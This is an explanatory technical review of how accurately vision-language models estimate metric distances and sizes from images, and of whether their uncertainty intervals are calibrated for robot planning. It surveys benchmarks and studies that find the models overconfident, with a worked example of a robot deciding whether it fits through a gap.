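# Calibrated uncertainty in vision-language distance estimates for safe robot action

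## Why is distance from a single image hard, and what is calibrated uncertainty?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a living room and asked how far away the chair is, it will answer with something like "about 3 metres". An estimate of distance or size in real units is called a metric estimate, and robots have begun to plan with them. A robot that already uses a vision-language model to find objects and follow spoken instructions can also get distances from it, with no hardware beyond a camera, and pass them to its planner, the software that chooses its actions. The planner then needs an estimate of how wrong each distance might be, which is hard to judge from a photograph.

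### From pixels to a written number

*Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (Yu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard vision-language model as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of tokens, the small units that the network processes. A projector converts these into a form the language model can use. The language model then reads them with the question and writes its answer one text token at a time. Training normally corrects only the text, so the network never has to reproduce the image in three dimensions.

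A vision-language model generates a distance as tokens, just as it generates words. Qwen models write one token per digit, while newer Llama models have a single token for any number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Most numbers take several tokens, and *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) notes that the order of magnitude often depends on later tokens. For example, a model that writes digit by digit and has written "1" may still end up with 1.5 metres or 15 metres.

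A ranging sensor such as LiDAR measures distance by timing a pulse of light out and back. A vision-language model instead produces likely text, which for distances depends a good deal on what is usual for the objects in the question. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (Grange and Glantz, 2026) tested how much by asking Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 401 questions about distances between objects in filmed rooms, with the images and again without them. The score is the share of ten error tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that an answer meets. The model scored 0.46 with the images and 0.29 without, so the wording of the question alone was enough for nearly two thirds of the result. An answer that holds steady as the camera moves doesn't prove much either. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) found that a steady answer can come from typical values in the training data.

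Some newer variants also produce a depth map, which gives a distance for every pixel. Yu and colleagues' own model, DepthVLM, does this with a small extra output module. It is far more accurate than a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.5, which came within 25% of the true depth about 41% of the time. However, DepthVLM also infers distance from appearance.

### Scale ambiguity

Any point along a given line of sight from the camera would appear at the same pixel, so a photograph records a point's direction but not its distance, as Wu and Chen (2025) explain in *VGLD*. A room half the size and half as far away would produce the same picture.

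For a single object, similar triangles give the exact relation:

Z = f · H / h

Here Z is the distance, f the camera's focal length in pixels, H the object's real height and h its height in the image, also in pixels. With f = 1000, a chair 0.90 m tall that fills 300 pixels from top to bottom is 1000 × 0.90 / 300 = 3.0 m away. A toy chair 0.45 m tall would produce the same pixels at 1.5 m.

Z is proportional to H, so a percentage error in the size becomes the same percentage error in the distance. If the assumed height of the chair is 20% too large, the estimated distance is 20% too long, however far away the chair is. Errors in different factors multiply, so a size 10% too large and a focal length 10% too large together give a distance 21% too long.

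Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024), who developed *Metric3D v2*, a network for single-image depth, say that solving the equation requires the focal length, the object's size in the image and its real size. They regard the image size as easy for a neural network to extract, and the real size as something networks are good at estimating because they can recognise the object. Recognition does help to tell a car from a toy car, but it helps less within a category. If ordinary chairs are between 0.75 m and 1.05 m tall, a network that always recognises a chair could still place the one in the example above anywhere from 2.5 m to 3.5 m away, unless something else in the picture narrows the range.

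Estimating distance also requires the right focal length, because a chair appears the same size in the image if the focal length and the distance both double. Resizing an image changes its focal length in pixels. If software halves the image, the chair is 150 pixels tall, and a program that still uses f = 1000 will put it at 6.0 m instead of 3.0 m.

Supplying the focal length can greatly improve distance estimates if the network has a proper input for it. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent depth networks on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes, and counted an image as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. MoGe-3 failed on 23.8% of images when it had to estimate the focal length and on 7.7% when it was given the true camera data. Grange and Glantz instead typed the camera data into a vision-language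 model's prompt, which made the results worse, with the score falling from 0.46 to 0.17. They tested nothing larger than Qwen3.5-4B, so a bigger model may do better.

Words can also indicate scale. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Prior, Vision as Calibration*, point out that "car" and "toy car" imply very different distances for the same outline. They use a caption only to set a range of plausible scales and let the image select a value within it. This caution is warranted because Wu and Chen show that an earlier method, which took its scale from the caption alone, gave substantially different distances for the same photograph when its caption was replaced with one of similar meaning. Distance estimates that a robot gets by asking questions in words are likely to be somewhat sensitive to wording too.

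The field therefore separates metric depth estimation, which gives distances in real units, from relative depth estimation. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines relative depth as depth up to an unknown scale, and sometimes an unknown shift as well. Relative depth is enough to place the chair in front of the wall and halfway to it, but a robot can't use it alone to decide when to brake. *CeRLP* (2026), a navigation system that starts from relative depth, has to recover the scale s₁ and the shift s₂ in 1/Z = s₁·d + s₂ before it can plan a path, where Z is the metric depth and d is the network's raw output.

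Most of the severe errors are also errors of scale. In 78.8% of the failures in tests by Jiang and colleagues, the shape of the scene was right and only its overall size was wrong. In principle, one known length in such an image, such as the width of a standard door, would be enough to correct every distance in it. The exception was DepthVLM, the only one of the 11 that was built on a vision-language model. Only 17% of its failures were of this kind, and the rest had errors of shape that no single length can correct.

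### A robot in front of a gap

The running example is a wheeled robot that needs 0.70 m of free width. It must decide whether to enter a gap between a chair and a wall. From a camera image, its vision-language model estimates that the gap is 0.80 m wide.

If the gap is at the same distance from the camera as the chair, and is 267 pixels wide where the chair is 300 pixels tall, the focal length cancels and the gap's width is H × 267 / 300, where H is the chair's height. The gap is then 0.80 m wide if the chair is 0.90 m tall, which is enough for the robot to fit, but only 0.67 m wide if the chair is a low-backed one of 0.75 m, which is too narrow. Any width the model states for the gap implies a height for the chair, even if the model never does this calculation. Overestimating the chair's height by 15 cm is therefore enough to cause a collision.

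### Intervals, coverage and width

A planner given only "0.80 m" cannot tell how far off the estimate might be. A prediction interval instead gives a range, from a lower end l to an upper end u, that is meant to contain the true value at a stated rate. This rate is called the nominal level and is usually written 1 − α, so a 90% interval has α = 0.10. A vision-language model can give an interval when asked, but it generates both ends by the same process as the estimate itself.

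Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value when checked against measurements. Uncertainty is calibrated when coverage matches the nominal level, and overconfident when coverage falls short. If a tape measure shows that only 60 of 100 gaps lie inside their 90% intervals, the intervals are badly overconfident. A count of 87 would not show overconfidence, because chance alone moves the count for a perfectly calibrated method between roughly 84 and 96. Coverage can also exceed the nominal level. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) found that the 80% intervals of two influenza models covered 88% and 100% of the outcomes over one season.

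Coverage is a property of many cases together, and it is easy to get by cheating. An interval from 0.10 m to 5.00 m will contain the width of nearly any gap in a house, and no robot can do anything with it. Useful intervals must be valid, in that they reach their nominal coverage, and also narrow. The interval score, or Winkler score, puts both demands into one number. For a true value y it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

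and lower is better. The last term is zero whenever the interval contains y. At the 90% level 2/α is 20, so a miss of one centimetre costs as much as 20 centimetres of extra width; at 99% it costs as much as two metres. The score is what statisticians call proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the benefit: forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe, so there is nothing to gain from shading an interval in either direction.

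Suppose the gap is really 0.67 m wide. Four possible 90% intervals would fare as follows.

| Interval | Width | Miss | Score | What the planner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 to 0.82 m | 0.04 m | 0.11 m | 2.24 | The robot fits (wrong) |
| 0.10 to 5.00 m | 4.90 m | none | 4.90 | Nothing |
| 0.62 to 0.90 m | 0.28 m | none | 0.28 | Nothing yet; 0.70 m lies inside |
| 0.64 to 0.69 m | 0.05 m | none | 0.05 | The robot does not fit (right) |

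The enormous interval scores worst, as intended. For example, in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026), a worst-case bound with guaranteed full coverage scored above 10, while the best valid alternative scored 0.276.

In the first two rows, though, the confident wrong interval scores better than the useless one, even though it would lead the robot to hit the chair. At the 99% level the same two intervals would score 22.04 and 4.90 respectively, which reverses their order. The score therefore depends on a nominal level that somebody has to choose with the consequences in mind. It also penalises a gap estimated 11 centimetres too wide the same as one estimated 11 centimetres too narrow, although the first error leads to a collision and the second to a detour. Bracher and colleagues make a related point about epidemics, that the choice of scoring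 rule could depend on the consequences of different errors.

### Uncertainty in the scene, ignorance in the model

An interval can be wide for two reasons. Sometimes the image does not contain the answer. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a blank wall, which may be 1 m or 5 m away, and no amount of training will reveal which. This uncertainty in the scene is called aleatoric uncertainty. In other cases, the network fails to extract an answer that the image does contain, perhaps because its training images included few low-backed chairs. This uncertainty in the model is called epistemic uncertainty, and better training can reduce it. Methods such as *HybridFlow* (2025) try to quantify both with a single model. If a planner receives only one interval, that interval needs to be wide enough to account for both combined.

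The remedies differ. Against uncertainty in the scene the robot needs new information, such as a second viewpoint, a known length or a sensor reading. One part of the study by Jiang and colleagues shows what extra content in the picture can do. A robot arm had filmed the same tables along the same path twice, once bare and once with objects on them, and the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 networks. (Objects bring texture and shape as well as familiar sizes, so the comparison does not isolate which of these helped.)

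Photographs that defeat every network seem to be rare. Jiang and colleagues ran 18 evaluations, testing some networks both with and without camera data, and only 13 of the 4,406 images produced failures in all 18. Picking the best result for each image after the fact would cut the failure rate to 0.2%. They call that figure optimistic because a network that always overestimates will sometimes be right by luck. A robot also can't pick the best result without already knowing the true distance.

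## How accurate are the distances and sizes that vision-language models give?

Researchers have tested vision-language models on thousands of distances and sizes with known true values. The average errors range from about 10% of the true value to many metres. Much of that range comes from differences between models and between scenes. The scoring method also matters, because most methods count some answers as correct that would make a robot crash.

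### What the scores accept

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error in metres, whether the estimates are too long or too short. It is convenient because planners work in metres, but a few large misses can dominate the average. If nine estimates are 5 cm off and a tenth is 5 m off, the MAE is about 55 cm, which is not close to any of the ten errors. The mean relative error divides each error by the true distance before averaging, which makes near and far objects easier to compare.

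Other scores set a tolerance and report the share of answers that meet it. With a factor of 2, any answer between half and twice the true value is right. With a factor of 1.25, the answer must lie between 0.8 and 1.25 times the true value. Mean Relative Accuracy (MRA), the score that Grange and Glantz used, gives partial credit. For an estimate ŷ of a true value y, it is

MRA = (number of tolerances t in 50%, 45%, …, 5% for which |ŷ − y| / y < t) / 10

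and a benchmark reports the average over all its questions.

The robot from the running example needs 0.70 m of free width. Suppose the gap beside the chair is really 0.67 m wide and there is also a passage 6 m wide.

| True width | Estimate | Error | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 1.25 | MRA | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 m | 0.80 m | 0.13 m | Yes | Yes | 0.7 | Enters and hits the chair |
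| 0.67 m | 0.55 m | 0.12 m | Yes | Yes | 0.7 | Goes round, correctly |
| 0.67 m | 1.00 m | 0.33 m | Yes | No | 0.1 | Enters and hits the chair |
| 6.00 m | 7.00 m | 1.00 m | Yes | Yes | 0.7 | Enters, correctly |

The estimates of 0.80 m and 0.55 m get nearly the same score, although only the first leads to a collision. An estimate of 0.70 m for this gap is 4.5% too high and gets a perfect MRA of 1.0, but it still sends the robot into the chair.

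The scores can also rank the same models differently. *DM-KG* (2026) compared models on street scenes from SpatialRGPT-Bench, a public set of spatial questions. GPT-5.4 came within 25% of the true distance on 56.3% of questions, compared with 46.7% for SpatialRGPT, a model built for such questions. But GPT-5.4 had the larger MAE, 5.60 m against 4.52 m, because it was much further off when it was wrong. This is a problem for a robot that cannot tell which estimates are wrong.

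### ViewDiag: stable answers and large errors

Bhat and Yamasaki built a test set called ViewDiag to find out whether a model that gives the same distance from every viewpoint has understood the scene. It has 1,308 questions about the distance between two marked objects, covering 176 pairs in 80 scenes. Each pair appears in 2 to 10 pictures taken from different positions, with an average of 7.43. The pictures come from three existing collections: Hypersim (computer-generated rooms, 941 questions), ScanNet (real rooms, 72) and KITTI360 (streets filmed from a car, 295).

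Bhat and Yamasaki calculated the true distances from the depth and camera data in these collections. They excluded objects that were too small, had too little depth data or shifted too much between views. The models were given one picture at a time and answered without random sampling, so any change in an answer came from changing the picture.

The comparison was with ZoeDepth, a network that only estimates depth. The median depth it gave for each object was used to place the two objects in space and calculate the distance between them.

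| Model | MAE | 95% confidence interval | Share of answers taken up by the commonest one | Effective number of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 4.07 to 5.09 m | 1% | 450 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m | 5.19 to 6.38 m | 4% | 147 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 5.57 to 6.82 m | 19% | 12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m | 5.74 to 7.06 m | 30% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 5.78 to 7.02 m | 40% | 7.2 |
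| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 7.11 to 8.51 m | 56% | 3.2 |

DepthLM is a vision-language model trained specifically for depth, and the four below it are general models. Their confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the order among InternVL3, MiniCPM and Qwen2-VL means little. SpatialRGPT had an MAE of 7.54 m despite its specialisation. VILA1.5-3B had the highest MAE, 15.14 m, but this fell to 6.84 m when Bhat and Yamasaki multiplied all its answers by a single constant, so much of its error was in scale.

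Errors were much larger on roads than indoors. On the real rooms of ScanNet, the best model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, had an MAE of 0.58 m, though on only 72 questions. On roads, the MAE was 8.10 m for ZoeDepth, 15.34 m for DepthLM and 16.57 m for Qwen2-VL-7B. Road questions make up 23% of the set but, going by these averages, about 60% of DepthLM's total error. The same averages imply indoor errors of about 3.6 m for ZoeDepth, 3.5 m for Qwen2-VL-7B and 3.0 m for DepthLM, so ZoeDepth ranks first overall only because it is much better on roads. The ScanNet result is probably the most relevant for a household robot, and 0.58 m is most of the width of the robot in the example.

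The last two columns of the table measure how concentrated the answers are. If p(y) is the share of a model's answers that equal y, the effective number of different answers is 1 / Σ p(y)². A model that used four answers equally often would score 4. LLaVA-1.6 gave the same number for more than half of the questions, which covered both living rooms and streets. Some of the contrast with ZoeDepth is an artefact, because a calculated distance has many decimals and hardly ever repeats, while a language model tends to write round numbers. But rounding can hardly explain an effective number of three answers to 1,308 questions.

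This concentration explains how a model can be consistent and wrong. The true distance between two objects stays the same when the camera moves, so a good model should give a steady answer, but so will a model that usually falls back on the same few numbers. If a robot drives round the chair, asks again and gets "0.80 metres" a second time, the repeated answer is very weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

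Bhat and Yamasaki also compared hidden states, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, within some of the models. For each model, they used 512 pairs of views that had produced the same answer to within 10 cm. In SpatialRGPT the hidden states were almost identical, so the change of viewpoint had barely affected them. In Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM they differed in all 512 pairs. Bhat and Yamasaki read this as evidence that many different internal states lead to the same stock answer. A perfect model would also give one answer for different views, so the result points to a fault only in combination with the large errors.

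ViewDiag is good evidence that steady estimates can be inaccurate, but its errors in metres are a poor guide to what the best current models can do, because Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-1.6, VILA1.5 and SpatialRGPT all date from 2024 and none of the models tested is a large commercial one.

### DepthLM: depth from text labels

DepthLM, which is unrelated to DepthVLM, had the lowest error of the vision-language models in ViewDiag. In *DepthLM*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary vision-language model could match dedicated depth networks without any new parts. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using text as the only training target. Each training example has a photograph with a small arrow drawn on it, a question about how many metres the point marked by the arrow is from the camera, and a sentence giving the distance to two decimals.

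DepthLM learned from one labelled pixel per image, whereas a dedicated depth network usually learns from tens of thousands. After training on about 16 million images, the small model gave more than 80% of its answers within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Cai and colleagues conclude that a variety of images matters more than dense labels.

Marking the point with an arrow on the image made the models' answers much more accurate. When Cai and colleagues gave the point's pixel coordinates in the question instead, the share of correct answers on indoor scenes dropped by about 15 percentage points, presumably because a small error near an edge puts the point on a different object. Seed1.5-VL, a model from another developer that had learned with coordinates, still improved from 24% to 40% when they replaced its coordinates with markers.

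The other change was to resize every image to a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The same chair at the same distance then always has the same height in pixels, and the model no longer has to estimate the focal length. Resizing roughly doubled the accuracy compared with using the original images. Writing the camera data into the question did not help, which fits the experience of Grange and Glantz.

Over eight collections of indoor and outdoor images, the larger DepthLM model's estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance on 83.8% of points, compared with 37.0% for GPT-5 and 34.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Always answering "2.0 metres" would score 18.6%. On two of the indoor collections, GPT-5, a leading general model in 2025, was only somewhat better than this constant answer, scoring 47% and 54% against about 38%.

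DepthLM was about as accurate as dedicated depth networks. On the datasets with comparable results, its share of correct answers was slightly higher than Metric3D v2's and well above Depth Pro's, but UniDepthV2 beat it by about 9%. DepthLM also keeps edges sharper. Dedicated networks tend to smear depth across the boundary between two objects, which leaves stray points in the space between them. Cai and colleagues mention that sharper edges would help in judging whether a robot can pass between two objects. DepthLM is a little noisier on flat surfaces.

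These results seem to clash with ViewDiag, in which DepthLM's error on roads was almost twice that of ZoeDepth. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, DepthLM got 75% on DDAD, a set of street scenes, and ZoeDepth got 27%. But Cai and colleagues mostly asked for the distance from the camera to a point, while ViewDiag asked for the distance between two objects. When they trained a version on several tasks at once, it got 83% on distances from the camera and 66% on distances between objects, with only 42% for pairs of points in DDAD. MAE also gives much more weight to long distances. Depth from the camera is easier to teach than the distance between two objects, such as the width of a gap.

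### Filmed rooms: VSI-Bench and ReVSI

VSI-Bench, which Jihan Yang and colleagues published in 2025, is the most widely used test of spatial questions about filmed rooms. Its questions on absolute distance, object size and room size are scored by MRA. The benchmark has two serious problems. First, some questions can be answered without the video. *SpatialDuet* (2026) describes a cleaned version that keeps only the 2,362 of 5,130 questions that a text-only model could not answer from patterns in the questions and answers. Second, some of the reference answers are wrong. *ReVSI* (2026) traced many of these errors to incomplete 3D scans, which had produced physically impossible heights for doors and windows.

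*ReVSI* rebuilt the test with 5,365 hand-annotated objects in 381 scenes and checked every question against the frames the model receives. It removed distances below 1 m and objects whose size hardly varies, such as beds. The table gives the MRA in percent, with a baseline that uses only the frequencies of the answers.

| Model | Distance between objects | Object size (longest side) |
|---|---|---|
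| Frequency baseline | 40.1 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 70.4 |

Models score far better on sizes than on distances. GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of the baseline on distances, and the open Qwen model beat both commercial ones. The size scores need some caution because a model may rely on knowing how big a fridge usually is. When *ReVSI* replaced the video with black frames, InternVL3.5-8B still scored 50.3 on sizes, against 65.0 with the real video. Qwen3-VL scored below 1 on black frames, which is reassuring, but it could still rely on typical sizes once it recognises an object. Grange and Glantz found that geometric tools greatly improved distance estimates but hardly improved size estimates.

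Most models scored higher on distances in *ReVSI* than in VSI-Bench, even though the distances are longer. *ReVSI* attributes this partly to the score, mean relative accuracy (MRA). An error of 13 cm gives an MRA of 0.2 at 0.30 m, 0.7 at 0.67 m and 1.0 at 6 m. For Qwen3-VL-32B, MRA stayed about level across the range, while the error in metres rose noticeably beyond 6 m. Longer distances can therefore raise a model's average score even if its error in centimetres is no smaller at the short distances where a robot is about to touch something.

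### Near, middle and far

A robot often has only a single photograph. In *SpatialMem*, Zheng, Chen and Li (2026) tested this case with MetricBench, a set of 658 questions about rooms and streets. They counted an answer as correct if it was within a factor of 1.25 of the true value. They tested general models and RoboRefer, a vision-language model for robots that has a depth encoder.

| Model | Rooms: camera to object | Rooms: object to object | Rooms: size | Streets: camera to object | Streets: object to object | Streets: size |
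|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 17.1% | 27.4% | 31.4% | 20.9% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.6% | 37.3% | 24.4% | 38.2% | 16.0% | 66.7% |
| RoboRefer-8B | 71.9% | 19.7% | 5.7% | 47.1% | 29.1% | 12.6% |

The general models estimate sizes well in street scenes, where most objects are cars, trucks and people with fairly standard dimensions, and poorly in rooms. This appears to contradict *ReVSI*, but Zheng and colleagues ask harder questions. They ask for width, height and length from one picture and average the three ratios, whereas *ReVSI* tests only the longest side and uses a video.

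RoboRefer is accurate only on the distance from the camera to an object, and only at close range. Zheng and colleagues split these questions by distance into three equal-sized groups. RoboRefer got 84.5% right up to 1.2 m but only 12.0% beyond 6.7 m. They attribute this to training data with mostly near objects. A dedicated depth network loses accuracy much more gradually. In *DM-KG*, the largest Metric3D v2 network, supplied with the focal length, had a mean absolute error of 0.26 m at 5 to 10 m, 0.57 m at 10 to 20 m and 1.73 m beyond 20 m, which is between 3% and 5% of the distance at every range.

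Models do poorly on distances between objects in most of these tests. *Metric-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, gives a few known lengths in each indoor picture to set the scale. Even so, current models were much better at depth than at width or height, and did badly on the distance between two objects, such as the gap between a chair and a wall.

Scores for a single model also vary a lot between tests. On the distance questions in SpatialRGPT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues got 10.1% for GPT-5.4, while *DM-KG* got 56.3%. *DM-KG* used only street scenes and coloured in the objects in question, and the prompts probably differed too. Robot builders should therefore test the model with their robot's own camera, rooms and wording before trusting a published figure.

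### The newest models

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compares ten models, including recent ones such as OpenAI's Astra, Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The models could run Python code while answering. On a mixed set of numerical questions about space, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a mean relative error of 16%, and the four models named above had errors of 17% to 21%. A 16% overestimate would turn a gap of 0.67 m into one of 0.78 m.

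Huang and colleagues also built GeoProbe, 168 cases in which they vary camera motion, object motion and the objects that give a sense of scale, mostly in computer-generated scenes. They separated errors of scale from errors of shape in the depth answers by calculating the relative error twice, first for the raw answers and then after multiplying the answers in each case by the single factor that best fitted the true depths.

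| Model | Relative error in depth | After correcting the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-397B | 31.2% | 20.3% |

Gemini 4 Argon and Qwen-397B have equally large raw errors, but correcting their estimates with one known length would remove most of Gemini's error and only about a third of Qwen's. Gemini's error was also very consistent, with its typical estimate too short in all 60 runs. A robot that always underestimates its distance from obstacles will brake early, which is annoying but rarely dangerous. Astra's 10% error is much lower than GPT-5's a year earlier, but the scenes are different, and synthetic ones may well be easier than a cluttered kitchen.

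Vision-language models can still miss an object's movement when the camera also moves, as a robot's camera does whenever the robot drives. Huang and colleagues asked models how far an object had moved between two images. With a fixed camera, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon noticed the movement in all 50 cases. When the viewpoint changed a lot, Astra missed it in 26 cases and Gemini in 37.

### Compared with people

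The best comparison with people covers spatial judgement in general, and few of its questions are about metres. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) put 1,400 questions about everyday photographs to people and to more than 25 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On multiple-choice questions about size and scale, people got 88.9% right and the best model got 55.2%. On depth and occlusion (which object is in front, and what it hides), people got 74.1% and the best model 58.3%. When they had to answer the size questions in their own words, people got 65.5% and the best model 44.1%.

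The order is probably different for distances in metres. Cai and colleagues describe dedicated depth networks as better than people at judging distance from an image, so matching human eyesight would be a modest target for a model that has to give distances in centimetres.

People are much better than vision-language models at noticing that an object is absent. *ReVSI* removed every frame showing a certain kind of object from a video, then asked how many of those objects there were. People correctly answered zero in all 997 cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 74.0% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 62.3%, and models with extra training on spatial questions in at most 8.1%. If a robot asks a model for the distance to a chair that has just left the picture, the model may well give a number.

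## Do the models' reported uncertainties match their errors?

There are several ways to get an uncertainty from a vision-language model, and in nearly every test so far it has been too small for the model's errors. In the most direct test, on the widths of sidewalks in Seoul, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true widths contained fewer than half of them. Some of these methods do not seem to have been tested on measurements in metres, so the evidence on them comes from counting, general knowledge and questions about which of two objects is larger.

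### How to get an uncertainty out of a model

| Method | What the software does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks for the distance and a percentage | Text output |
| Stated interval | Asks for a lower and an upper end | Text output |
| Sampled spread | Asks the same question many times and looks at how much the answers vary | Text output from a model whose answers vary |
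| Token probabilities | Reads how probable each possible next token was | Probabilities, which many commercial services withhold or restrict |
| Internal states | Trains a small extra network to read a range from the model's hidden states | The model's weights |

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) uses a typical prompt for stated confidence, which asks for a best guess and a score from 0% to 100%. For a distance, the percentage means little without a definition of how close an estimate must be to count as correct. "0.80 m, 90% confident" could mean within a centimetre or within a factor of 2, and the difference matters for a robot that needs 0.70 m of free width. A stated interval avoids this problem.

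Small models sometimes do not state their confidence. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), SmolVLM omitted it in 14 of 15 attempts. Qwen2-VL-2B stated it every time when the prompt included a worked example, but never when the prompt only described the format.

A distance usually takes several tokens, so its probability depends on all of them. Suppose a model that writes digit by digit gives a probability of 0.95 to "0" before the decimal point, 0.5 to "8" after it and 0.6 to a final "0". The 0.95 only concerns whether the gap is narrower than a metre. The probability of exactly "0.80" is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.29. To build an interval, the software would also need the probabilities of answers that the model did not write, such as "0.67".

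*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* shows that small networks can save time by recovering several quantiles of a language model's numerical answers from its hidden states, without repeated sampling. But they recover the same distribution that sampling would produce, including its faults.

### Thirty answers and a laser

Lieu, Cadoni and colleagues (2026) compared the sampled spread with field measurements in *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* They took 514 photographs of sidewalks around four sites in Seoul, with the phone 1.0 m above the ground. They used a laser distance meter to measure the clear width, which excludes space taken up by street furniture and other fixed obstacles. The widths ranged from 0.9 to 10.2 m and averaged 2.97 m. They also measured each sidewalk's slope along and across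 the walking direction.

Four models estimated these quantities: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Each model answered each question 30 times in separate calls, with random sampling on. The prompt for width required a single number in metres, not a range, so the study tests the spread of the sampled answers rather than intervals stated by the models. Lieu and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 30 answers as a 90% interval. This interval runs roughly from the second smallest answer to the second largest.

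An interval from only 30 answers is slightly too narrow. If the true width behaved like one more answer from the model, it would lie between the second smallest and second largest answers in 27 of 31 cases, or 87% of the time, but the actual coverage was far lower.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average interval width | True width below the interval | True width above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
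| GPT-5.2 | 42.4% | 0.89 m | 50.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.8% | 1.28 m | 59.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.3% | 1.32 m | 56.2% | 4.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.5% | 2.47 m | 52.7% | 1.8% |

When the models' intervals missed the true width, they were nearly always too high, because all four models overestimated the widths. The median overestimate ranged from 0.40 m for GPT-5.2 to 1.05 m for InternVL3.5-8B. InternVL's intervals were almost as wide as the average sidewalk, but they were so high that they still missed more than half of the true widths.

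Overestimating the width is the dangerous error for the robot at the gap. GPT-5.2's 0.40 m error is about 13% of the average sidewalk width. The same percentage error on the 0.67 m gap would be enough to send the robot in, though nobody has shown that the percentage is the same for gaps between furniture.

Lieu and colleagues think the models may have estimated the whole paved strip between the kerb and the buildings, even though the prompt asked for the "clear horizontal walking width". If so, part of the error comes from misreading the question rather than misjudging distance. When Lieu and colleagues tried a longer prompt with explicit definitions on ten images, the answers shifted, but the shape of each model's distribution stayed about the same. A robot would have the same difficulty, since it also needs the clear width and its prompt would have to specify that in words.

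The intervals for slopes were no better. They covered 33% to 47% of the slopes along the sidewalk and 17% to 40% of those across it. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest coverage, 17%, because its estimates of the slope across the sidewalk clustered near zero, with intervals averaging only 0.71° wide. When the models' intervals missed, the true slope was sometimes above and sometimes below them, so the models were overconfident even without a strong bias in one direction.

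These results cover particular model versions, none of them the newest, and come from one prompt per quantity and photographs from a single city. Lieu and colleagues could use the measured widths to correct the coverage to 90%, but the best model's intervals then extended about 1.0 m on either side on average.

### Answers that agree and are wrong

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats with little variation. To look for such errors, Lieu and colleagues selected the quarter of the images on which each model's 30 width estimates agreed most closely. The intervals for these images averaged less than 0.5 m wide and missed the true width in 77% to 90% of cases, whereas a calibrated method would have missed it in 10%. For the slope across the sidewalk, GPT-5.2's intervals missed the true slope on 96% of its most consistent images.

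The high miss rate of the narrowest intervals shows that close agreement among a model's answers does not bring a correspondingly small error, which a robot would need in order to use agreement as a sign of accuracy. It does not prove that the models make larger errors when their answers agree. A narrow interval is easier to miss, so the narrowest intervals would have the most misses even if spread and error were unrelated.

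This could happen because sampling varies the model's random choice of tokens, so it reveals only the errors that change from one run to the next. If a model treats the low-backed chair in the running example as an ordinary chair 0.90 m tall in every run, its 30 answers will cluster around 0.80 m and none will come near the true 0.67 m. Stock answers like those in ViewDiag would have the same effect, although Bhat and Yamasaki turned off random sampling and so did not measure the spread.

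Some models' repeated estimates don't vary at all. Lieu and colleagues planned to include Claude Opus 4.6, but in a pilot on ten images it gave the same width all 30 times for each image, under the same sampling settings as the other models. Its estimates were about as close to the laser measurements as theirs. Lieu and colleagues attribute the lack of variation to how the service was running that version, and ten images are too few to say more. Software that treats agreement between repeated estimates as certainty would have given each of these estimates an uncertainty interval of zero. A provider could also cause this problem in a working robot by changing its service, and the distance estimates might look as good as before.

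Repeated sampling is also slow. On a single workstation graphics card, 30 width estimates for one image took about 20 seconds with Qwen3-VL-8B and 26 with InternVL3.5-8B. The same number took about 50 seconds with GPT-5.2 and 209 with Gemini 3 Flash. A robot moving at 0.5 m per second would travel 25 m while it waited for GPT-5.2. Parallel requests would shorten the wait, but each distance would still need 30 calls.

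### Intervals that the model states itself

No published study seems to have asked vision-language models for distance intervals in metres and then checked them against measured distances. The most similar tests either use questions without images or ask for counts.

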